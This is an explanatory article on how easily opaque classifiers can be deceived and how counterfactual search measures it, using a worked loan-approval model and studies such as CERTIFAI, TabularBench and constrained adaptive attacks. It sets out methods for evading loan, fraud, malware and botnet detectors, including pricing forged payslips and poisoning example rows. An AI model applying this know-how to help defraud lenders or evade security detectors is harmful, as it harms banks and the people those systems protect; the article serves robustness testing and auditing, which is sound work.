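# How easily an opaque classifier can be deceived, and how counterfactual search measures it

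## Opaque classifiers, crafted inputs and counterfactuals

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "approve" and "deny", and postal services use them to read handwritten digits on envelopes. Most classifiers learn their rule from past examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on crafted ones. A small, carefully chosen change to the input can often turn a "deny" into an "approve", or make the model misread a digit. Researchers in adversarial robustness study how small such changes can be and how hard they are to find.

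A model is opaque when the tester cannot see its parameters (the numbers that training sets) or cannot interpret them. Many people who need to know how easily a classifier can be deceived are in this position. An outside auditor may have only a web form to type into, and even the engineers who own a neural network may have millions of parameters that they cannot interpret. Such testers have to send inputs and read the outputs.

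### Scores, boundaries and access

Most classifiers compute a number, the score, before they output a class. With two classes, the model compares the score with a threshold. With more, it computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest. A very small loan model is enough to show how this works:

score = 3u − 4v − 1

Here u is the applicant's income and v is their debt, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The bank approves when the score is above zero. An applicant with average income and debt, at (0, 0), scores −1, so the bank denies the application. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes, here the straight line 3u − 4v = 1. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, the boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions that nobody can draw.

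How much a tester can learn depends on their level of access. A tester who knows this model's parameters (3, −4 and −1) can work out everything about it by hand. For a neural network, the same access lets the tester compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. Many fast attack methods require the gradient.

A tester who sees only a model's scores can still learn how its inputs affect them. In the loan model, three queries (a query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns) are enough to recover the weights. The input (0, 0) returns −1, (0.1, 0) returns −0.7, and (0, 0.1) returns −1.4. Dividing the changes in score, 0.3 and −0.4, by the 0.1 change in input gives the weights 3 and −4. A neural network doesn't have a short list of weights to recover, but a tester can still use differences between scores to find which changes to a given input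 raise its score.

With label-only access, the same three queries all return "deny", so the tester has to keep changing the input until the answer flips. Researchers use "black box" loosely for any access short of the parameters. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) use it for a model when the tester can see only its predictions, and they distinguish their method from earlier ones that need gradients.

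### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A counterfactual is an input that changes the model's decision while staying as close as possible to the original. An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the model misclassifies. The perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered input.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates both with a woman whose bank rejects her loan application. A counterfactual might be that she would have received the loan if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. She can act on that or use it to contest the decision. But suppose the form also asks about pets, and she could get the loan by claiming two more than she has. The bank probably wouldn't ask for proof. The altered form is an adversarial example because it changes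 the decision while nothing about her has changed.

One search can produce either. Freiesleben writes it as a single optimisation problem, which is to find the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

where x is the original input, f is the model and y is the decision the searcher wants. The term d measures how far the input has moved, d′ measures how far the model's answer still is from y, and λ sets the balance between them. Sharma and colleagues put the same task as a constraint: minimise the distance, subject to the decision being different. The correct class appears in neither version. The search therefore returns a close input with a changed decision, and someone still has to judge whether the new decision is a mistake (researchers disagree over whether the two concepts are really one, and Freiesleben holds them apart).

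Attacks on classifiers predate counterfactual explanations of them. In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning spam filter could defeat another by working out which words to add to a message. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers evade linear filters by inserting "good" words. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on non-linear models, which many researchers had hoped would hold up better. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that year that image networks change their answer after perturbations too small for people to notice. Counterfactuals came from philosophy, where David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had analysed "if S were the case, Q would be the case" by asking whether Q holds in the closest possible world in which S does. Freiesleben credits Wachter and colleagues with applying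 this account to algorithmic decisions in 2017, partly with European data-protection law in mind. Two years later Sharma and colleagues used counterfactuals to test robustness, reasoning that a model is harder to fool if its counterfactuals lie farther from the original inputs on average.

### Two senses of "easily fooled"

A model may be easy to fool because a tiny change to the input is enough, or because such a change takes little effort to find. The minimal distance measures the smallest sufficient change, as the distance from an input to the nearest allowed input with a different decision. It is a property of the model and the input, regardless of who is searching. Effort includes the queries, computing time and knowledge needed to find a change, and it depends heavily on the searcher's access to the model.

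Two experiments on handwritten digits give an idea of how much the effort needed to deceive a classifier varies. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had the network's parameters and needed one gradient computation per image. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Sharma and colleagues, working from predictions alone, began with 30,000 candidate images and refined them over 1,000 generations. The networks and the measures of closeness differed, so the two sets of altered images are not comparable, but the second method clearly took more computation. Finding a nearby boundary can therefore take a lot of computation, though reaching even a distant one may take little if the bank publishes its weights.

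A tester can also set a budget, meaning the largest perturbation, cost or number of queries the attacker may use, and check whether any attack within it succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

### Measuring the smallest change

"Smallest" has no meaning until the tester chooses a measure. The denied applicant at (0, 0) needs one more point of score, so the changes in income and debt must satisfy 3Δu − 4Δv = 1. (Strictly, approval takes a hair more than that.)

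Under Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is the missing score divided by the length of the weight vector. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the minimal distance is 1/5, or 0.2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.12, −0.16), which represents slightly more income and slightly less debt.

If the limit ε instead applies to the change in each feature, the best strategy is to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score. Income then adds 3ε and debt adds 4ε, for a total of 7ε, so the applicant reaches the boundary at ε = 1/7, about 0.143. Goodfellow and colleagues use this reasoning for linear models in general, where such a change can raise the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

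If the measure is the sum of all changes, the smallest total comes from changing only debt. Debt has the largest weight, so each unit of change has the most effect there, and a reduction of 1/4 is enough.

These three figures describe the same applicant and the same boundary, so 0.143 under one measure doesn't mean the model is weaker than 0.25 under another. The choice of measure should depend on what the attacker can do and what an observer would notice. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues limit the largest change to any pixel because an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the range. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this reasonable but arbitrary, since it gives a change in one corner pixel the same size as an equal change across the whole picture. For tables that mix numbers and categories, Sharma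 and colleagues combine the absolute changes in the numerical features with a count of mismatches in the categorical ones.

Now suppose the bank adds 100 features, each with a weight of 0.5, and the applicant is average on all of them. The score is still −1, but a change of ε to every feature now adds 7ε + 50ε = 57ε, so the score reaches the boundary when ε is 1/57, or about 0.018. If one standard deviation of income were €14,000, the income change needed to reach the boundary would fall from €2,000 to about €246, with an equally small change to every other feature.

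| Measure of change | Divide the missing score by | 2 features | 102 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | root of the summed squared weights | 0.2 | 0.141 |
| Largest single change | sum of absolute weights | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| Sum of changes | largest absolute weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So extra inputs most help an attacker who can change all of them slightly, but they don't help one who is limited by the total change. If someone moved each of the 102 features up or down by 1/57 at random, only one of the 2¹⁰² combinations would reach the boundary. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still have a boundary close by.

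Tanay and Griffin object that high dimension does not necessarily make a classifier easier to deceive. As the number of input dimensions grows, the scores of ordinary images grow too, and the change an attacker needs may grow with them. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each set. The perturbation that made the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits was no less visible on the large images than on the small ones. However, the added pixels were mostly interpolated from the original ones.

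The loan model suggests that this matters a good deal, because having many inputs makes a model easier to fool when they carry separate information. If all its features vary independently, the standard deviation of applicants' scores grows only from 5 to about 7.1 while the divisor grows from 7 to 57, so a typical applicant ends up much nearer the boundary. If the 100 new features are copies of a single one, the standard deviation grows to about 50 and the attacker gains nothing.

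### Why adversarial examples exist

Three explanations of adversarial examples have dominated the discussion. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers choose network components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that many tiny changes to an input then add up, as they do in the loan model. Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the class boundary. A boundary can separate the classes well and still run close to the data if it tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and this tilt barely reduces accuracy. In one of their calculations, tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class of only 0.2% of the points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to patterns in the data that predict the class but that people do not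 use and that a small perturbation can reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. The relabelled set looked mislabelled to people. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each original class always received the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore carry real information about the classes.

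Ilyas and colleagues note that their result leaves room for other causes of adversarial examples. There is stronger evidence against the linear account. Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear image problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not enough to cause them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, whereas the linear account assumes that they share one.

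Newer proposals offer further explanations for adversarial examples but don't settle the question. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are vulnerable because they represent more features than they have neurons, which makes the features overlap and lets an attacker change one through many others. They could vary this overlap directly only in toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, also uses toy models and connects this idea with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Training on attacked inputs made the networks drop exactly the 70 features designed to be fragile.

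Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so almost any image lies close to it. Natural images of a class extend in roughly 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues say the field has reached no consensus on the cause.

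Adversarial examples may well have more than one cause. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered images also moved the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting point. With changes of at most 3/255 per pixel, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the other four, which suggests blind spots peculiar to the attacked network. At 8/255 that share was 0.2%, and nearly all the attacks exploited patterns the networks shared. Because the smallest successful changes are the least likely to show up on a similar model, a tester who wants the minimal distance of a particular model probably has to run the search on that model.

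## Stating who the attacker is and what they can change

The denied applicant at (0, 0) can reach the bank's decision boundary by moving a Euclidean distance of 0.2. That figure assumes the applicant can freely misstate both income and debt by any amount. Few real applicants can do this, so before searching for a deception, a tester should write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

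In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker fairly completely for loan approval. They tested tabular foundation models, which classify a new row of a table using labelled example rows. Their attacker wants an approval and knows the model's weights and the example rows. The attacker can change only the new row, by a distance of at most 0.5, and must keep its values possible (a salary can't be negative). A tester who changes any of these conditions may reach a different conclusion about the same model.

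### The decision the attacker wants

A loan applicant wants to turn a denial into an approval. If a tester also measures how easily approvals turn into denials, the average includes a change that applicants have no reason to seek. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models, therefore attacks only one class in each dataset, such as rejected loans or phishing addresses. It also skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, since those need no attack. One of its five datasets concerns survival in intensive care, where the attack turns a predicted death into a predicted survival, and it is harder to say who would want that change.

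With more than two classes, the tester also has to decide whether the attacker needs a specific wrong class or can use any of them. A vandal who wants a postal machine to misread a digit can use any other digit, but a forger who wants a 1 on a cheque read as a 7 needs a 7. The nearest wrong class is never farther away than a chosen one, so a model always looks at least as easy to fool when any error counts.

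### What the attacker knows and how often they can ask

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, describe ten attackers on tabular models. They start from five levels of access:

- the model's parameters and all of its training data
- the training data, plus queries to the model
- the training data alone
- part of the training data, for example 10%
- similar data from elsewhere, such as another bank's public credit records

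Attackers at the last three levels can't query the model, so they train a surrogate (a copy that imitates the target) and use it to prepare their attacks. Each level has two versions, one where the attacker knows the rules that valid data obey and one where they don't. If an attacker breaks those rules, a monitoring system may quarantine the application and return a rejection.

Testing against the best-informed attacker gives the worst case for the bank, as long as the search uses that attacker's access well. A tester who assumes the attacker can only query the model should also say what the model returns. Simonetto and colleagues describe their query-only attacker as seeing a binary output, but the search they use for that attacker reads the model's probabilities. Their results may therefore overstate the risk to a bank that returns only "approve" or "deny".

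The number of queries can matter even more. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces an attack that tries a fast gradient method and, where that fails, a slower genetic search, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far. They ran it on models that detect traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). After 100 rounds of genetic search, one neural network still classified 94% of the attacked class correctly. After 200 rounds the figure was below 40%, and after 1,000 it was zero. Two other networks resisted the attack throughout, and raising the permitted distance made little difference.

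In the 2023 version of the attack, each round produced 100 new candidates, so 100 rounds needed roughly 10,000 queries per input. A botnet operator with a copy of the detector could easily run that many, but a person filling in loan applications could not. The network that fell from 94% to zero might be safe enough against an attacker who gets only a few dozen tries.

### Which features the attacker can change

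Suppose the bank verifies debt with a credit bureau, so the applicant can misstate only income. The missing point of score must now come from income alone:

3Δu = 1, so Δu = 1/3, or about 0.33

The minimal distance rises from 0.2 to 0.33. At €14,000 per standard deviation, the applicant has to overstate their income by about €4,667. Because the applicant can now change only one feature, the Euclidean length, the largest single change and the sum of changes are equal, so the choice between them no longer matters.

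If income and debt are independent and follow bell curves, and every denied applicant has a Euclidean budget of 0.5, then an applicant who can change both features can gain up to 2.5 points, which is enough for 34% of those denied to be approved. An applicant who can change only income can gain up to 1.5 points, enough for 21%. Verifying debt therefore cuts the attack success rate by about two-fifths without any change to the model.

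The search that Sharma and colleagues built lets a tester give each feature a range, list its permitted categories or freeze it at its original value. They show why these limits are needed with a network that predicts the risk of diabetes. For one person, the search without limits returned a counterfactual that cut body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible. With limits, it returned one that lowered glucose from 115 to 71. For a second person, the search raised age from 34 to 44 without limits and lowered glucose from 168 to 89 with them.

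The two bad proposals need different treatment. A body mass index of 10.1 looks wrong whoever reports it, so every test should use a range that excludes it. Nobody can become ten years older to change a prediction, but anybody can write a false age on a form. A tester who wants to give patients useful advice should therefore hold age fixed, while one looking for deceptions should let it vary unless someone checks dates of birth.

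An attacker may also be able to influence data other than the input. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two tabular foundation models on network traffic and gave their attackers different powers over the 2,000 example rows. One attacker could add an artificial pattern to 10 rows and label them "benign". One model then accepted 96% of the malicious traffic that carried the pattern, and the other accepted nearly 100%. Another attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, which caused no systematic loss of accuracy even when the attacker chose a fifth of the rows.

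### Which rows of a table could exist

Almost any small change to a photograph gives another photograph. Tables are less forgiving, because a small change can produce a row that describes nothing. Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into four types: features that cannot change, upper and lower limits, data types (continuous, whole-number or categorical) and relations between features. A perturbation δ is allowed only if

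‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule

where ε is the distance budget.

An attack that works with fractional values can fail when a feature must be a whole number. Suppose the loan form records income in whole thousands of euros. The applicant needs an extra €4,667, so the smallest overstatement that works is €5,000, a distance of about 0.36. Some attacks find a fractional answer and then round it. The 2023 version of the Constrained Adaptive Attack rounds towards the original value to stay within the limits. This applicant would then report only an extra €4,000 and still be denied, so the tester has to query the model again after rounding.

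Categories need their own rule because engineers often store a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0s elsewhere. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) treat a row as invalid if these columns contain no 1, more than one 1, or any value other than 0 and 1. Their tool penalises such rows when it scores a model. Replacing one category with another changes two columns by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tester does not rescale those columns, a distance limit of 0.5 rules out every change of category.

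Relations between features are the hardest to handle. In credit data, a person cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. In a web address, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address, and if "http" appears, a slash must too. Separate ranges for each feature, like those in Sharma and colleagues' search, cannot express such rules.

Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule. For the rule a ≤ b, the penalty is the larger of 0 and a − b, so a row with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2. The attack looks for a row that changes the decision and has a total penalty of zero. If a rule determines a feature exactly, such as a ratio calculated from two other columns, the attack recalculates that feature after each step.

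TabularBench applies these rules to five datasets, which vary widely in size and in the number of rules.

| Data | Class under attack | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | rejected loans | 28 | 9 |
| Phishing | malicious addresses | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive care | patients who died | 186 | 31 |
| Botnet detection | malicious connections | 756 | 360 |
| Malware detection | malicious software | 24,222 | 7 |

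The benchmark's appendix lists ten rules for credit scoring instead of nine. According to the appendix, the attacker cannot change the 19 credit features that the lender controls, but can change 432 of the 756 botnet features.

### What the rules do to the results

Adding a rule can only remove options from the attacker. The nearest allowed input with a different decision is therefore at the same distance or farther away, so true robust accuracy stays the same or rises. Yet Simonetto and colleagues conclude from TabularBench that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are.

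This happens because they put the original row back whenever an attack produces an invalid one, and count the attempt as a failure. If an attack ignores the rules, this scoring makes the model look more robust than it is. Counting invalid rows as successes would understate its robustness. A robustness figure for tabular data is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says how invalid rows were handled.

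In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, LowProFool, an older attack that ignores relations between features, reduced a credit-scoring network's accuracy on the attacked class only from 69.5% to 69.2%. The newer Constrained Adaptive Attack reduced it to 7.9%. Across four datasets and five network designs, LowProFool produced valid deceptions for 3 inputs, while the gradient-based half of the newer attack produced them for more than 6,500.

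These figures don't isolate the effect of the rules, because the attacks also differ in how well they search. An earlier gradient attack that does account for the rules left the same credit network at 69.5%. TabularBench more directly compares attacks that account for the rules with attacks that don't. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to one kind was unrelated to robustness to the other. So no standard correction can turn an unconstrained success rate into a realistic one, and the tester has to run the search again with the rules in place.

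### Feature vectors and real objects

Attackers usually can't edit a feature vector directly. They edit a program, a web address or network traffic, and software then computes the features from it using a function φ. A search that returns the vector x′ is useful to an attacker only if they can build an object z′ for which φ(z′) = x′, and such an object may not exist. Simonetto and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem and cite Pierazzi and colleagues among the researchers who have described it.

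The malware features in TabularBench include the share of each possible byte value in a file and the libraries the program imports. Padding the file to raise one share lowers others, because the shares add up to one. Removing an import may stop the program from working. In credit scoring, applicants control what they declare, but the bank may derive further features from it by a process outsiders can't see.

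This gap can make a model look easier or harder to fool than it is. It looks easier when no real object matches the vector. But one edit to a real object can also change many features together, so an attacker may cover a long distance in feature space with little work, and a test with a small distance budget would miss that attack.

Building real objects for every test takes a lot of work. Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose work Simonetto and colleagues follow, compared attacks on text, malware and botnet detectors and suggested altering feature vectors under strict rules instead. That seems reasonable where the rules capture most of what makes an object possible, which seems more likely for a loan form than for a working program. Nassiri and colleagues let every feature of their network traffic change and enforced no protocol rules, so they claim only that the models have weaknesses in feature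 space, not that anyone could send the traffic.

### Putting a price on each change

The bank can't use a distance to judge whether anyone would bother to cheat. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose using the attacker's cost instead. They assign a cost to each change in each feature and add up the costs. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and changing a category can have a cost too.

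Suppose that faking evidence of income costs €600 per standard deviation and hiding debt costs €1,000. With the model's weights of 3 and 4, raising the score by one point costs €200 through income and €250 through debt. The applicant at (0, 0) needs one point, so the cheapest deception is to overstate income by 0.33 standard deviations, for €200. When the measure was the sum of changes, the best route was to change debt alone, so adding prices switches the best route from debt to income.

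The next question is what the loan is worth to the applicant. Kireev and colleagues define the attack's utility as

utility = gain − cost

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin. With a margin of zero, the attacker will pay anything up to the gain.

Suppose a borrower who intends to repay the loan would save €500 in interest compared with the next lender. The applicant at (0, 0) would come out €300 ahead by cheating, but an applicant who is 4 points short would have to pay €800 and would lose money. At these prices €500 buys 2.5 points, so cheating is profitable for the same 34% of denied applicants as before. With the same model and prices, a fraudster who wants a €10,000 loan and doesn't intend to repay it could spend up to €10,000 on cheating. That buys 50 points, more than practically any denied applicant needs, although a limit on believable incomes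 might stop some of them first.

The same calculation can include the risk of getting caught. If the applicant has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose €4,000, the expected loss is €200. This lowers the utility for the applicant at (0, 0) from €300 to €100. A somewhat better fraud team could make the deception unprofitable.

For some applications, the prices of an attacker's changes can be based on real markets. In their study of Twitter bot detection, Kireev and colleagues assume that attackers can buy accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets. In their data on payment fraud, the attacker can change only the card type, the email domain and the device. The defender needs only a lower bound on the prices, because a model that resists attackers at low prices also resists those who pay more.

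### Should the budget be a small distance?

Most research on adversarial examples still limits the attacker to changes within a small distance of the original input, for good reasons. Distance is easy to compute, and an attack that exceeds the limit can move back to the nearest permitted point. Researchers can apply the same limit to hundreds of models and rank the results. A small enough change also probably leaves the correct answer the same, so the tester doesn't have to judge every altered input. Simonetto and colleagues add that large changes may alert the staff who check some decisions by hand. They kept Euclidean distance because nobody had tested the alternative measures of what people notice against human judgement or against one another.

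Kireev and colleagues object that the limit comes from images and makes little sense for tables. They describe a fraudster who starts with a $200 transaction from an Android phone. It is unclear whether anyone would notice a change to $201 or from Android to iPhone, and it may not matter, since the fraudster would gladly move to $2,000 if the detector allowed it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument about adversarial examples in general in 2018, saying that real attackers can often submit whatever works without staying close to any original.

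In the loan model, a test that allows only small changes can badly understate what an attacker can do. Suppose a forger charges €200 for a payslip, whatever salary the customer wants on it. Overstating income by three standard deviations then costs the same as overstating it by a third of one. A test with a distance budget of 0.5 would find that 21% of denied applicants could cheat their way to approval by misstating only their income. A forged payslip that overstates income by three standard deviations adds 9 points to the score, which is enough to get about 91% of them approved.

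Distance still seems the better choice for comparing two models on the same data, since the ranking doesn't depend on a guess about the price of a payslip. Cost is better for deciding whether a particular bank has a problem, although a figure in euros may be out of date within a year and means little at another bank.

Existing tests tend to cover only part of what a bank would need. TabularBench enforces relations between features but ignores the cost of changing them. Kireev and colleagues include that cost but treat the changeable features as independent. Djilani and colleagues describe a system that attempts both, CaFA by Ben-Tov and colleagues, which accounts for cost and extracts rules from the data automatically. Djilani's team could not use it on their own credit, phishing and intensive-care data because there were too many rules.

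## Searching for the nearest input that changes the decision

Once the tester has written down which inputs the attacker can reach, the rest is a search problem:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, c is any allowed input, f is the classifier and d is the chosen distance. For the loan model, a tester who knows the weights can solve this with one division. Most models have no such shortcut. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for ordinary neural networks, as Pal, Medeiros and colleagues point out in *DASH* (2026), so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Testers therefore mostly use heuristics, which often find a good answer but can't prove it is the best.

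### Trading distance against the score

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, replaced the constraint with a penalty. They look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score and y′ is the score the searcher wants. As in Freiesleben's later version, the weight λ sets the price of missing the target. When λ is small, the cheapest answer is to stay near x and miss the target. When λ is large, missing costs more than moving. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

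If the target score is 0 and d is the squared Euclidean distance, the search moves the applicant at (0, 0) straight towards the boundary by a distance of 5λ/(25λ + 1).

| λ | Distance moved | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.192 | −0.038 |
| 100 | 0.1999 | −0.0004 |

The distance approaches the true 0.2 without reaching it, so the bank would deny all of these applications. The tester has to aim for a slightly positive score, or push the final answer over the boundary and query the model again. Wachter and colleagues' experiment on predicting diabetes also narrowly missed its target. They asked what would give three women a risk score of 0.5, and all three answers scored 0.51. If the threshold were 0.5, a woman who started above it would still be above it.

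Minimising this objective requires the model's scores and works best with gradients. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a gradient method normally used to train neural networks. Such a method can stop at a local minimum, an input that no small step improves even though a better one lies elsewhere, so they started from several random inputs and kept the best result. A tester who sees only scores can use a slower method such as Nelder-Mead, which compares the objective at a handful of points, as Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*. The tester can also estimate each gradient from differences between scores, which takes one query per feature plus one more, or 785 queries per step for a 28 × 28 image.

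With label-only access, the objective is nearly useless because every denied input gets the same label and therefore the same penalty. A small step in any direction reveals nothing about where the boundary is.

Categories cause a different problem, because the search treats every feature as a number it can change gradually. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values for race such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the negative values but leave the fractions. So they ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

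That fix takes only two runs for one feature with two values, but five categorical features with six values each would require 6⁵ = 7,776 runs. Sharma and colleagues considered the fix infeasible for a standard census dataset with many categorical features.

Fixing race also exposed a problem with the distance. The search now returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in a grade average was small under plain squared distance. Wachter and colleagues then divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their own median) and summed the results. Under this measure, the search did not change any of the five students' grade averages. It changed their exam scores, for example from 39 to 34, and also changed the two black students' race to white.

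### Breeding candidates from decisions alone

CERTIFAI, the method of Sharma and colleagues, needs neither scores nor gradients. It starts on the far side of the boundary and works back towards the original input with a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate random inputs, keeping those that receive a different decision from x, until the population is full.
2. Give each candidate a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so that closer candidates are fitter, and select the fittest.
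3. Mutate some of them by changing some of their feature values arbitrarily. The probability of mutation is 0.2.
4. Cross some of them over by swapping feature values between candidates. The probability of crossover is 0.5.
5. Query the model and discard every candidate that has lost the new decision.
6. Return to step 2 until the search reaches a set number of generations, then output the fittest candidate.

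If there are more than two classes, the tester can choose a target class, and step 5 then discards any candidate the classifier assigns to another class. Sharma and colleagues set the population size to the square of the number of features, up to 30,000, and chose the number of generations by trying several values.

Suppose the search for the applicant at (0, 0) uses Euclidean distance and starts with three candidates that the bank approves: (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5). The third is the fittest. One generation might go as follows.

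| Candidate | Origin | Score | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | random | 2 | 1 | kept |
| (0, −1) | random | 3 | 1 | kept |
| (0.5, −0.5) | random | 2.5 | 0.71 | kept |
| (0.5, 0) | crossover of the first and third | 0.5 | 0.5 | kept |
| (0.2, −0.2) | mutation of the third | 0.4 | 0.28 | kept, now the fittest |
| (0.1, −0.1) | mutation of the third | −0.3 | 0.14 | discarded, since the bank denies it |

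The search uses only whether each score in the table is positive. After one generation, the smallest distance it has found is 0.28, compared with a true minimum of 0.2.

The remaining gap gets harder to close as the candidates improve. Suppose a mutation replaces one feature of (0.2, −0.2) with a random value between −3 and 3. The chance that the result is closer and still approved is about 1 in 45 if the feature is income and 1 in 60 if it is debt. If the mutation replaces both features at once, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,600. This is why the method needs many candidates and generations, and why searching inputs with hundreds of features takes so much computation.

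The answer also depends on the distance that defines fitness. For tables, the 2019 version of CERTIFAI uses

d(x, c) = (share of numerical features) × (numerical change) + (share of categorical features) × (categorical mismatch)

The numerical change is the sum of absolute changes. Sharma and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation when they have the training data, which an outside tester usually doesn't. In their 2020 version, they drop the two shares and simply add the two parts.

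The choice between the 2019 and 2020 formulas can change which deception counts as nearest. Suppose a loan form asks for income, debt and type of employment, and an applicant could get approved either by overstating income by 0.7 or by claiming a different type of employment. The 2019 formula gives a distance of 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47 for the income lie and 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 for the employment lie, so the employment lie is nearer. Under the 2020 formula the distances are 0.7 and 1, which makes the income lie nearer.

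For images, Sharma and colleagues argue that Euclidean and absolute distances match human judgement poorly. They use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They define distance as 1/SSIM, so identical images are at distance 1 rather than 0, and an SSIM of 0.8 gives a distance of 1.25. A tester can't compare these distances with the per-pixel limits that most image attacks use.

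### Tens of millions of queries for one digit

Sharma and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits with 99.46% accuracy. They treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature and ran 30,000 candidates for 1,000 generations per image. They show ten of the resulting pairs, in which the altered digit looks nearly identical to the original but the network classifies it differently. So a search that uses only a network's decisions can fool a very accurate one. They give no success rate, though, and ten examples aren't enough to estimate how often the search works or how much a typical digit has to change.

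The search calculates fitness without querying the model, but it has to query the model to check every new candidate's decision. One image can therefore take up to 30,000 × 1,000 = 30 million queries. A candidate that neither mutation nor crossover has altered doesn't need a second check. If the two operations apply independently, they alter about 60% of candidates per generation, which reduces the total to about 18 million. Random images rejected while filling the first population would add more queries.

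On the tester's own computer, 30 million queries take about three and a half days at 100 queries a second, and a graphics processor that handles many images at once could be much faster. Against a deployed system that allows 1,000 queries a day, the same search would take 82 years. The method therefore suits owners and auditors who hold a copy of the model, or an attacker who has trained a surrogate and hopes the result carries over to the deployed system.

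Searches on tabular data need fewer queries, but still many. For the diabetes network, which has 8 features, Sharma and colleagues used 500 candidates and 300 generations, or up to 150,000 queries per person. For census records with 14 features, they used up to 500,000. The genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues, which also uses the classifier's probabilities, needed only about 10,000 queries for its first 100 rounds.

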